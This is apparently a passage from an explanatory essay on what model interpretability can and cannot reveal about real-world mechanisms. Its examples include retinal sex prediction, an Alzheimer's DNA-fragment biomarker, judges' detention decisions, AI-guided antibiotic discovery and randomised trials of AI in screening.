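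Saliency maps are evidence that a model relies on something in the highlighted areas of an image, but they don't identify the feature. In a study of diabetic eye disease by Delavari and colleagues, the maps highlighted the macula, the central part of the retina, in women, and the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggested that women might be at higher risk of swelling in the macula, but acknowledged that the maps couldn't show whether the models had detected any swelling.

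Feature visualisation works like training, except that the program adjusts the image instead of the weights. It starts with a photograph or random noise and repeatedly changes each pixel slightly to raise the score for "male". The result exaggerates whatever the network responds to. Without extra constraints it usually looks like static, so researchers add some, and the picture depends partly on which ones they choose. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that feature visualisations, like saliency maps, can show convincing structure that has little to do with the model's computation.

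In distillation, researchers choose features they can name and fit a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to them. If the simple model predicts almost as well as the network, the named features are enough for the task. The network may still rely on other features, since equally accurate models can use different inputs.

All these tools examine the model, so none of them can show that a feature is part of the real-world mechanism. To show that, researchers need to test the feature on new data or in an experiment.

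### Fourteen hypotheses about the retina

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used a network to look for sex differences in healthy retinas (*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, *PNAS Nexus*, 2023). They divided the work into four phases and used new photographs for each round of testing.

In the first phase, they trained and tested a network on 4,746 photographs from a public collection and a Vancouver hospital. They left out eyes with any disease so that the network couldn't use differences in disease rates between men and women. The network's AUROC was 0.658 on held-out images from the public collection and 0.728 on those from the hospital.

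In the second phase, they looked for clues in saliency maps and feature visualisations. The maps mostly highlighted the optic disc and blood vessels. When the program altered photographs to look more male to the network, it added thick tubes resembling vessels and gave the optic disc a sharper edge. When it made them look more female, the disc faded. The researchers used these observations to write 14 hypotheses, each about something they could measure, such as "the area around the optic disc is darker in males".

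In the third phase, the researchers tested all 14 hypotheses on 100 new photographs. They used software to trace the vessels and, where appropriate, adjusted lengths and areas for the camera's angle of view. Nine hypotheses went on to the fourth phase, a second test on another 400 photographs with a correction for the number of hypotheses, and five passed. The table gives each difference between men and women in standard deviations.

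| Feature | 100 photographs | 400 photographs | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Number of nodes in the vessel network | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Vessel coverage, upper temple-side quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Vessel coverage, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | No |
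| Radius of the central vessel-free zone | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |
| Vessel coverage, lower temple-side quarter | 0.51 | 0.05 | No |
| Brightness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |

Every difference shrank in the larger test, most by more than two thirds. Differences usually shrink when researchers select the most promising results from a small sample, because some look promising by luck. Without the second test, Delavari and colleagues would have reported several differences that probably don't exist and greatly overestimated the rest.

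The evidence for the five remaining differences is still modest. The paper reports ten differences with p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 in the smaller test, but the researchers retested only nine, leaving out vessel coverage around the macula without giving a reason. The reported p-values also match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. One-sided tests are defensible here because the researchers had predicted the directions, but total vessel length and coverage of the upper quarter would have missed the threshold in two-sided tests. Some patients also contributed photographs of both eyes, which ordinary t-tests treat as independent.

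Other studies don't clearly support the idea that men have more prominent vessels. *The German National Cohort*, a 2026 study with 28,608 measurements of vessel density, found slightly higher density in women at younger ages. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* found no sex difference in density around the macula and described earlier results as inconsistent. Neither study measured quite the same things as Delavari and colleagues, so all the findings could be correct.

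### Teaching the features to people

Delavari and colleagues also tested whether people could learn to use the features. They showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and asked them to pick the man's. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of training, in which they read descriptions of the features and practised on 50 pairs with feedback, they scored 65.9% without feedback. A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs did just as well, improving from 52.0% to 66.2%.

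This is strong evidence that people learned something useful about the photographs. It is weaker evidence for the five features, because no comparison group practised with feedback but without the descriptions. Some participants may have picked up other cues during practice.

### How much of the stronger network's success the features explain

The ophthalmologists chose between a man's eye and a woman's, so their 65.9% accuracy is equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.66. This is close to the lower of the two scores for the network they indirectly learned from. But Poplin and colleagues trained a network on far more photographs, and it reached 0.97.

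We can estimate how far the five features could go. If they were independent and followed bell curves, the best combination of them would separate men and women by

D = √(0.27² + 0.30² + 0.21² + 0.19² + 0.24²) ≈ 0.55

standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of Φ(D/√2), or about 0.65. An AUROC of 0.97 requires a separation of about 2.66. The five features therefore provide at most about a fifth of the separation, and probably less, because the number of branches, the number of nodes and the total length of the vessels largely measure the same thing.

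A network would need more than a hundred independent features of this size to reach 0.97. It might instead have found a few much stronger features that nobody has identified. Delavari and colleagues could easily have missed these, since their network was much weaker and may never have learned them.

Part of the stronger networks' success may also depend on where the photographs came from. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes another network, trained on UK Biobank photographs, whose accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on external data. A full list of true sex differences in the retina might therefore not account for every network's score.

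#### Measurements chosen by hand

Takehiro Yamashita's group started from measurements eye doctors already used, such as the angles between vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour of the retina around it. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023), in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, report that a weighted sum of such measurements had earlier predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.779 for 112 young adults' eyes. Delavari and colleagues call this figure an accuracy and object that the group tested about 40 measurements on the same data without correcting for multiple tests. The missing correction is a good reason to doubt individual features, but it is less of a problem for the combined score, because the group predicted the sex for each eye using a formula fitted to the other eyes.

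The 2023 study followed 109 schoolchildren for three years. The formula predicted sex from 54 measurements, with an AUROC of 0.563 at age 8.5, 0.461 at 9.5, 0.655 at 10.5 and 0.731 at 11.5. Yamashita and colleagues attribute the rise to puberty. The sample was small and all the children went to one school, but the result is a useful clue about the mechanism in the world because it suggests when the sex differences develop.

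Only five measurements differed significantly between boys and girls at age 11.5, and their values overlapped on all five. Adding measurements that didn't differ significantly on their own still improved the predictions. Yamashita and colleagues argue that networks probably succeed in the same way, by combining many small differences. Their explanation fits the calculation above, but their formula doesn't show which features a network uses.

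Eye size may account for some of the features. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* reports that, within each sex, people whose retinas looked more masculine by these measurements tended to have longer eyes. The next step would be to measure how much of the sex difference remains between men and women whose eyes are the same length.

#### Vessel angles and the X chromosome

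Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, trained their own network to predict sex from UK Biobank photographs, with 82.9% accuracy. To find which parts of a photograph affected the prediction, they slid a grey square across it and recorded how the score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc changed the score strongly in 80% of 120 photographs. After examining hundreds of photographs that the network had classified confidently and correctly, they noticed that the angle between certain vessels near the disc differed between men and women.

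Yamashita's group had picked out the vessels because of an earlier finding about the shape of women's eyes. The two groups reached similar conclusions by different routes, so the difference in vessel angles is more likely to be real. But the angles aren't very informative. When Dieck and colleagues taught people to use such features in an online quiz, 210 participants averaged 54% accuracy on new photographs. They judged one photograph at a time, which is harder than choosing between two, but the ophthalmologists' 65.9% on pairs would still correspond to about 61% on single photographs.

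Dieck and colleagues also used their network to test a hypothesis. Women usually have two X chromosomes. One is inactive in each cell, but not always the same one, and the researchers wondered whether this created a visible patchwork in the retina that the network could detect. They tested the network on 36 photographs from people with Turner syndrome who had a single X chromosome and therefore no patchwork. It classified 33 of them as female, so the patchwork doesn't seem to be necessary.

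### Editing a photograph to test a feature

Instead of covering part of an image, researchers can generate a counterfactual image, a realistic version that the model classifies differently. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, made counterfactuals of retinal photographs with a diffusion model, a network that learns to generate realistic images by removing noise in small steps.

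Their method adds noise to a real photograph, stopping halfway to keep some of the original structure, and then removes the noise. At each step, the diffusion model steers the image towards a realistic retina, a classifier steers it towards the chosen class, and a penalty keeps it close to the original. The result might show how a healthy person's retina would have to look for the classifier to detect diabetic eye disease.

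Specialists couldn't distinguish these counterfactual photographs from real ones, though they were better at spotting counterfactual cross-sectional scans of the retina. The lesions added to the photographs made medical sense. Doctors could judge whether the changes were right because they already know the signs of diabetic eye disease. They couldn't do this for a network that predicts sex, so they would have to treat each change as a hypothesis, as Delavari and colleagues did.

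Even a realistic edit may change more than the researchers intended. If the diffusion model has learned that two features usually occur together, it may add both when the classifier responds to only one. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) raises the related concern that small edits to cross-sectional retinal scans may alter the subtle features that distinguish one person's eye from another's. The study uses separate classifiers for sex and eye identity to check whether the edited image still appears to show the same person.

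*A General Bézier Tree Encoding Counterfactual Framework for Retinal-Vessel-Mediated Disease Analysis* (2026) represents vessels as mathematical curves, so researchers can change one property, such as how twisted the vessels are, and generate a new photograph. If the classifier's answer then changes, that is good evidence that it relies on that property. The paper warns that people could misread such evidence as biological proof, although only the photograph has changed, not the patient's eye.

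### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, and enzymes tend to cut it between them, so many fragments are about 167 base pairs (DNA "letters") long. DNA also carries chemical tags called methyl groups, which help control which genes are active and whose pattern differs between cell types.

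Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, trained a model called Pleiades on DNA sequences and their methyl tags. It then used Pleiades to build a classifier for Alzheimer's disease, with blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. In January 2026, Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting AI models, published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, which reported what the classifier relied on.

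The researchers expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's. Using probes, they could read both methylation and fragment length from Pleiades's internal activity. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same activity and used attribution to find the features behind the classifier's answers. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

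To test the idea without Pleiades, the researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidate features for only 81 people. They drew 100 random resamples of the training data, selected features in each, and kept the 11 that were selected in at least 90 of them. They fitted a logistic regression to these 11 features and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. They also trained similar models on other features.

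| Features | AUROC on 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The result supports further research on fragment length, but if the true AUROC were 0.56, fragment length would be almost useless for diagnosis. The intervals are also too wide to establish that fragment length works better than methylation. The regression shows that fragment length may be informative, but Pleiades could combine the lengths differently than the regression does.

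The analysis also shows that what a model can do may differ from what it relies on. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, says Pleiades can identify which type of cell a fragment came from, and that brain and immune cells are predictors of Alzheimer's. This may be true, but the simple model that used only the cell type did little better than chance.

Goodfire states that fragment length may reflect the disease or only correlate with a confounder, and that finding out will take experiments. Sample handling is one possible confounder. If a blood sample waits too long before processing, white blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA. If patients' samples typically waited a longer or shorter time than other people's, a classifier could detect the delay. Testing the classifier on people from another study wouldn't reveal this if the same difference existed there.

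Goodfire also tested the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, and it scored 0.51. The researchers suggest that it may therefore distinguish Alzheimer's from other brain diseases. But a classifier that failed to work on this new dataset would produce the same score, so the test would have been more convincing if the dataset had also included people with Alzheimer's.

The company says it is testing the result on larger groups. By December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication or a detailed criticism. Fragment length is still only a candidate biomarker, although Goodfire's customer page, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, already presents it as a new class of biomarker.

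### Judges' decisions and defendants' faces

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) used a similar approach to study how judges decide which defendants to jail before trial. Their data came from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges detained 23.3% of the people arrested. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that a defendant will flee or commit another crime.

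They trained a model to predict the judge's decision from the charge, criminal record, age, sex and police photograph, and its AUROC was 0.780. A network given only the photograph scored 0.625. The photograph alone achieved 45% of the full model's improvement over chance, or about 27% by another measure of predictive accuracy. Judges detained the quarter of defendants with the highest photograph-based scores 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. Detention rates for people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes differed by only 4.8 points.

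Ludwig and Mullainathan stress that the network predicts what judges do, not what defendants will do. The real-world mechanism here is how judges make decisions.

Race, skin colour, age, sex and facial features that psychologists had already studied, such as apparent trustworthiness, together explained only 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. To find out what else affected the predictions, the researchers gradually altered photographs to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention. This produced pairs of faces that were as similar as possible except in the features that affected the prediction. Real photographs would have been much harder to compare, because any two faces differ in many irrelevant ways.

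The researchers worried that they could see almost anything in the faces, as people can in inkblots, so they paid members of the public to guess which face in each pair had the higher predicted risk and told them whether they were right. With practice, participants reached nearly 70% accuracy. When asked to describe the difference, many independently said that one face looked better groomed. Another group then rated real photographs for grooming, and their ratings correlated with the network's predictions.

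The researchers repeated the process with pairs that didn't differ in grooming. This time, participants noticed that some faces were wider or heavier. Judges more often released defendants who were well-groomed or heavy-faced. Detention rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the best- and worst-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the quarters with the heaviest and least heavy faces. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for demographics and the known facial features.

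That is still only a correlation. Grooming could be a sign of something else that judges notice, such as drug use or poverty, although the researchers found no evidence that this was the whole explanation. They also ran an experiment in which volunteers played the judge. Each volunteer saw criminal records with photographs that the researchers had randomly altered to look more or less groomed, or heavier or less heavy. The volunteers were more likely to detain people who looked less groomed or less heavy.

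Because the alterations were random, they can't have been a sign of anything else about the defendants. But the volunteers weren't judges, and their decisions had no consequences for anyone. Ludwig and Mullainathan say establishing whether these features affect real judges' decisions is beyond the scope of their study.

Their method can also produce only hypotheses that people already have words for. "Well-groomed" is a familiar idea, even if nobody had thought to test it in this setting, but there may be no concept for some of the signals in retinal photographs. Once people can name a feature, though, they can look for it in other settings. For example, someone who suspects that skin colour affects police decisions can compare stops by day with stops by night, when officers can see it less easily.

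### Evidence from outside the model

Hu and colleagues argue that a mechanism found inside a model can only suggest hypotheses about the world, because it may differ from the process that generated the data. Even a complete and accurate account of the model would therefore not remove what Sullivan calls link uncertainty.

They also think that knowing a model in detail is valuable because it leads to more precise hypotheses. "The area around the optic disc is darker in men" is much easier to test on people than "the network looks at the optic disc". Hu and colleagues recommend testing such predictions independently of the interpretability analysis and, where possible, without the model, for example with new datasets, new measurements or experiments.

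A useful test would give a different result if the feature were only an artefact or a proxy for something else. If sex hormones cause the differences in the retina, the differences should develop earlier in children who reach puberty early. If fragment length reflects Alzheimer's disease, it should still distinguish patients from healthy people when one laboratory collects and processes all the blood in the same way, without knowing who is ill. And if judges respond to grooming, letting defendants, in random order, wash and change before the hearing should affect how many go to jail.

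## When a prediction without an explanation is enough

Finding out why a classifier works can take years, and people can make some decisions without knowing. A prediction may be enough when a decision depends on what will happen rather than how to change it, provided someone has checked the model on similar cases. It may also be enough when people will test each prediction before relying on it, or when a trial has shown that patients do better if their doctors use the model.

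### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare two decisions in *Prediction Policy Problems*. Someone facing a drought who is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dances cause rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work only needs to know how likely rain is.

Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, meaning how good the result is for the person deciding. A small change in the action changes the payoff by

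dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) · (∂Y/∂X₀).

The first term is the direct effect of the action on the payoff. The payoff from carrying an umbrella depends on whether it rains, so calculating this term requires predicting Y. The second term includes ∂Y/∂X₀, the effect of the action on the outcome, which is a causal question. An umbrella has no effect on the rain, so its second term is zero. A rain dance has no direct effect on the payoff, so its first term is zero and its value depends entirely on whether it causes rain.

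Deciding to take an umbrella still requires some causal knowledge, because you have to know that umbrellas keep rain off. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the decision-maker already knows the payoff for each combination of action and outcome.

### Hip and knee replacements

One example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. Surgeons know that the operation improves life for patients who live long enough to recover. But it costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within a year gains little. Surgeons lack a forecast of which patients will die that soon.

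The researchers used insurance claims for 98,090 patients who had the operation in 2010. About 1.4% died in the first month and 4.2% in the next eleven. They predicted only the later deaths, because the operation may cause some of the early ones, which would bring back the causal term. They fitted a regression to 65,395 patients, using 3,305 variables, and tested it on the other 32,695.

Of the 1% with the highest predicted risk, 43.5% died in those eleven months, according to the paper's table. The text gives 56%, but the lower figure fits better with its statement that this group accounted for 10% of the futile operations. The researchers simulated reassigning operations from the riskiest 10% to eligible people with typical risk. This would have avoided 10,512 futile operations a year and redirected $158 million, but it would also have delayed surgery for 38,533 patients who would have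 survived the year.

Nobody needs to know why a patient's records predict death to use this forecast. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't settle who should have the operation, though. Suppose it costs a patient C in money and pain, and gives a benefit B to those who survive the year. If the chance of death is p, the operation is worthwhile when

(1 − p)B > C, or p < 1 − C/B.

If B is three times C, the limit is 67%, and the average patient in the riskiest 1% should still have the operation. If B is only 1.5 times C, the limit is 33% and that patient shouldn't.

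Moving operations from one group to another also assumes that both groups would benefit equally if they lived. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this indirectly and found that signs of need, such as visits to a doctor for joint pain, did not vary much with predicted risk.

Some of their other examples fit the umbrella model less well. One is offering a support programme to the young people at highest risk. They may not be the ones it helps most, and finding out who benefits is a causal question. A related problem, according to *From algorithms to action* (2024), is that models of patients' outcomes forecast what will happen if doctors keep making treatment decisions as before.

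The gains could still be large. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, estimated the social return on predictive algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and concluded that each would more than pay for itself. They took this as a reason for more development and careful evaluation, but not necessarily for immediate wider use.

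### London's argument from medical practice

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended the medical use of black boxes, models whose workings their users can't follow. His argument has four main premises.

Doctors often don't know why their treatments work, as with aspirin and lithium. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and how it works remains uncertain. Doctors understand the relevant causes far less well than engineers do, so they often can't explain a treatment the way an engineer can explain the design of a bridge, even though people expect experts to explain their decisions.

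The second premise is that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more of those people developed cancer and died than in the comparison group.

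Third, doctors' own judgements are often opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may go beyond what any trial has tested, and may not be able to say exactly how they weighed each factor.

The fourth premise is that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand means accepting more errors. If one model has a sensitivity of 90% and a simpler one has 85%, the simpler model will miss 50 more of every 1,000 people who are ill.

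London concludes that doctors should rely on careful testing where they lack causal knowledge, and that regulators should not require every model to be explainable. He would limit each model to the task researchers have tested it on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses. He also wants trials that compare models with ordinary care, and regular checks after hospitals adopt them.

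The comparison with drugs is persuasive but limited. Researchers gave lithium to patients and saw that it worked. Held-out accuracy is much weaker evidence because it doesn't show what happens when doctors act on a model's predictions. The equivalent of a drug trial is a trial in which doctors use the model, as London recommends. Lithium is also the same substance in every hospital, whereas a new scanner may change a model's input.

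### Computational reliabilism

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) gives a more general account of when people can trust a model they don't understand. According to its theory, computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing a model's result if the model is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from comparisons with known answers and experimental data, checks that a result isn't an artefact of the model, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgement.

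They doubt that using a second, simpler model to explain the first would solve the problem. Users would need a reason to believe that the second model describes the first correctly, and the second model's workings may be just as hard to check.

Durán and Jongsma distinguish believing a prediction from acting on it. Suppose a reliable model detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups accept the prediction and want to keep the baby safe, but the model can't be used to decide whether the infection or the side effects are the worse risk.

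They also acknowledge that reliability varies between institutions. Their example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommends cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at hospitals in New York and Copenhagen. A doctor therefore needs evidence about how the model performs in their own hospital, and that evidence may be scarce when the model is new there.

Durán and Jongsma are less clear about transparency. They argue that reliabilism doesn't require it, but later describe it as necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) replied in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, accepting some of the arguments but still seeing reasons for fear. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma report that a common worry among their critics was whether reliabilism could be an alternative to transparency.

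### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shares the doubts about explaining one model with another. If the explanation matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users can't tell which. But Rudin concludes, contrary to Durán and Jongsma, that developers should build models people can understand from the start.

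Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin compares it with a model that a computer learned from records in Broward County, Florida. This model predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
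- anyone with more than three earlier offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Florida data, its rates of correct and incorrect predictions were similar to those of COMPAS.

Anyone who reads the three rules can see which factors they leave out and allow for them. COMPAS doesn't use the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. The simpler model also needs fewer inputs, so data-entry mistakes are less likely. If each of 130 answers has a 1% chance of being entered wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130).

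Understanding a model can make it more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different methods performed within 1% of each other on the same data. The larger gains came after the researchers interpreted the results and corrected the problems they found in the data.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

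These arguments are about understanding the model, not the causes of arrests. The three rules show exactly how the computer reaches its answer, but not why young men are arrested more often. A judge who can read the rules still doesn't know whether a job, a treatment programme or a different policing policy would prevent the next arrest.

### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

London assumes in the fourth premise that hospitals sometimes have to give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary, especially for tables of data in which each column means something. Later research mostly supports Rudin's view for tables. The loan models described earlier had similar accuracies whether they were simple or complex. Sven Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven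 types of interpretable model with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off.

For images and language, the evidence favours London's view. Rudin believes developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but nobody has written down rules that match the best networks at predicting sex from the retina. In the experiments on sparse language models, making the models easier to interpret made them less capable.

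A hospital that wants to predict deaths from insurance records should try a simple model first, but to find tumours in x-rays it may have to choose between a network it can't fully explain and a less accurate method.

### Predictions that choose what to test next

The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that the need to explain a model depends on how people use its output. A doctor who treats the output as a conclusion needs reasons to believe it, while a scientist who uses it only to decide what to investigate gets those reasons from the investigation. Philosophers call these the contexts of justification and discovery, respectively.

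In one of Duede's examples, from mathematics, researchers suspected a connection between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property called the signature from the geometric properties, and it was right about 78% of the time, which suggested that a connection existed. They then worked out which inputs mattered most and used them to propose a formula. The first version failed on some specially constructed knots, so they revised it and proved the result. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it would be just as valid if the network had been wrong.

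A neural network predicted the locations of earthquake aftershocks with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for the existing theory. Researchers found that three physical quantities missing from the theory accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions, which made the network a useful clue. In *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* (2019), Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo later reached the same AUROC with a much simpler model, a two-parameter logistic regression.

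Even if we accept Duede's argument, tests cost money, so a laboratory needs some evidence that the model chooses better candidates than chance or a chemist would. The tests also check only the candidates people select, so if the model gives a good candidate a low score, nobody may ever find out.

### Halicin

Prediction without explanation suits antibiotic discovery because a laboratory can quickly test whether a molecule stops bacteria from growing. In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested 2,335 molecules on *E. coli* and found 120 that stopped most of its growth. They then trained a network to predict these results from the molecules' structures, and it had an AUROC of 0.896 on held-out molecules.

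They then applied the network to other collections, retraining it with the new results as they went.

| Collection | Molecules scored | Selected for testing | Tested | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and drug candidates | 6,111 | Highest scores | 99 | 51 |
| Drugs and drug candidates | 6,111 | Lowest scores | 63 | 2 |
| Anti-tuberculosis library | 9,997 | Highest scores | 200 | 0 |
| Anti-tuberculosis library | 9,997 | Lowest scores | 100 | 0 |
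| Part of the ZINC15 database | 107,349,233 | High scores, unlike known antibiotics | 23 | 8 |

About half of the top-scoring drug candidates worked, compared with about 5% of the training molecules. None of the molecules from the anti-tuberculosis library worked, but the network had given them all low scores, the highest about 0.37. Each of the eight active molecules from ZINC15 inhibited at least one of five species of bacteria.

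One of the 51 was a molecule that other researchers had studied as a diabetes treatment. Stokes and colleagues renamed it halicin. In five of six mice with wounds infected by a bacterium resistant to the usual antibiotics, it reduced the bacteria below detectable levels.

The network ranked halicin 89th, so it only just made the list of 99. The researchers also tried five other models, and four of them ranked it between 273rd and 1,987th. A team that used one of those four models and tested only its top 99 compounds would have missed halicin. What a search finds can therefore depend heavily on the choice of model, although halicin's effect on bacteria is the same whatever its rank.

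The network's prediction didn't explain how halicin kills bacteria, so the researchers investigated that separately. They tried to breed resistant *E. coli*, whose mutations might have revealed the target, but no resistance appeared in 30 days. They then measured changes in gene activity. Genes for movement became less active, as happens when bacteria lose the electrical and chemical gradient across their membrane, which supplies them with energy. Halicin was also weaker in less acidic conditions, and a fluorescent dye that responds to the gradient changed as expected. The researchers concluded that halicin disrupts the difference in acidity across the membrane.

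### Later antibiotics and their mechanisms

In 2023 a team that included Stokes used a similar network to search for drugs against *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium that often infects hospital patients. They tested 240 selected molecules, and nine worked, including one they named abaucin. *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials*, a 2026 review, describes how abaucin and a later compound, enterololin, act on the Lol pathway, which bacteria use to move certain proteins to their outer membrane.

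Researchers used AI to investigate how the antibiotic enterololin works, rather than to find it. *Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic* (2025) reports that they found it by testing 10,747 molecules in the laboratory, without a model to choose them. According to McMaster University's *Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD*, DiffDock, a model that predicts how small molecules bind to proteins, took 100 seconds to identify a group of proteins called LolCDE as the target.

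The model contributed less than this suggests. According to ContagionLive (2025), the researchers had already formed the LolCDE hypothesis from reading about similar molecules, and used DiffDock to explore it. The prediction alone was weak evidence, because the tests with altered binding sites showed that docking programs can place a molecule where it shouldn't be able to bind.

The experiments were much more convincing. The researchers bred resistant bacteria and found most of the mutations in the genes for LolCDE. MIT's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* adds that measurements of gene activity and an experiment that reduced production of the suspected target pointed to the same pathway. The whole investigation took six months and cost $60,000. Duede's argument therefore also applies to predictions about mechanisms. A model doesn't have to explain why it predicts a particular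 mechanism, as long as researchers then test the prediction.

Other models design new molecules. *Generative Deep Learning Pipeline Yields Potent Gram-Negative Antibiotics* (2025) describes a promising molecule from one such model and 40 variations that chemists made of it. Thirty of the variations were active against *Staphylococcus aureus* and 17 against *E. coli*. These rates can't be compared with halicin's, because the chemists started from a molecule that already worked. Experiments suggested that the best variation kills bacteria by producing highly reactive molecules.

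In June 2026, Nahas reported in *Scientists infected a 'vagina on a chip' with gonorrhea* on a search through 6 million molecules for a gonorrhoea treatment. The chosen drug cured the infection in a small device that imitates human tissue. Such a test is quick, but it falls far short of showing that the drug is safe and effective in people.

Finding a drug's mechanism is still slow, so researchers want to know early which molecules work in a new way. *Deep learning extracts MoA-specific signatures from high-throughput images* (2026) trained a network to recognise a drug's mechanism from images of bacteria treated with it. Drugs whose mechanisms were not in the training data formed a separate group, so a laboratory could investigate those first.

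### The MASAI trial of breast screening

Doctors can't test every prediction before they act on it, but they can run a randomised trial to test the policy of using a model. If patients whose care involves the model do better than the others by more than chance would explain, the policy caused the improvement.

The MASAI trial did this for breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally examine each x-ray. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women. In the AI group, a commercial system scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The system also marked suspicious areas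 (The ASCO Post, *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*).

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has missed them and before the next one is due.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

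The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. AusDoc's headline is therefore too strong. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it only just succeeded.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening also found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% less reading work for radiologists. The extra detections account for most of the rise in sensitivity. The published rates imply roughly 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers with AI, compared with 262 and 93 without it. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Some cancers found at screening would never have caused symptoms, so higher sensitivity doesn't necessarily save more lives.

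The saving in work is a clear benefit, however, and the hospitals obtained it without an explanation of each score.

### The electrocardiogram trial

In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested a model that uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to predict whether a hospital patient is at high risk of dying. The trial included 15,965 patients and 39 doctors. In one group, doctors received the model's report and a warning about high-risk patients.

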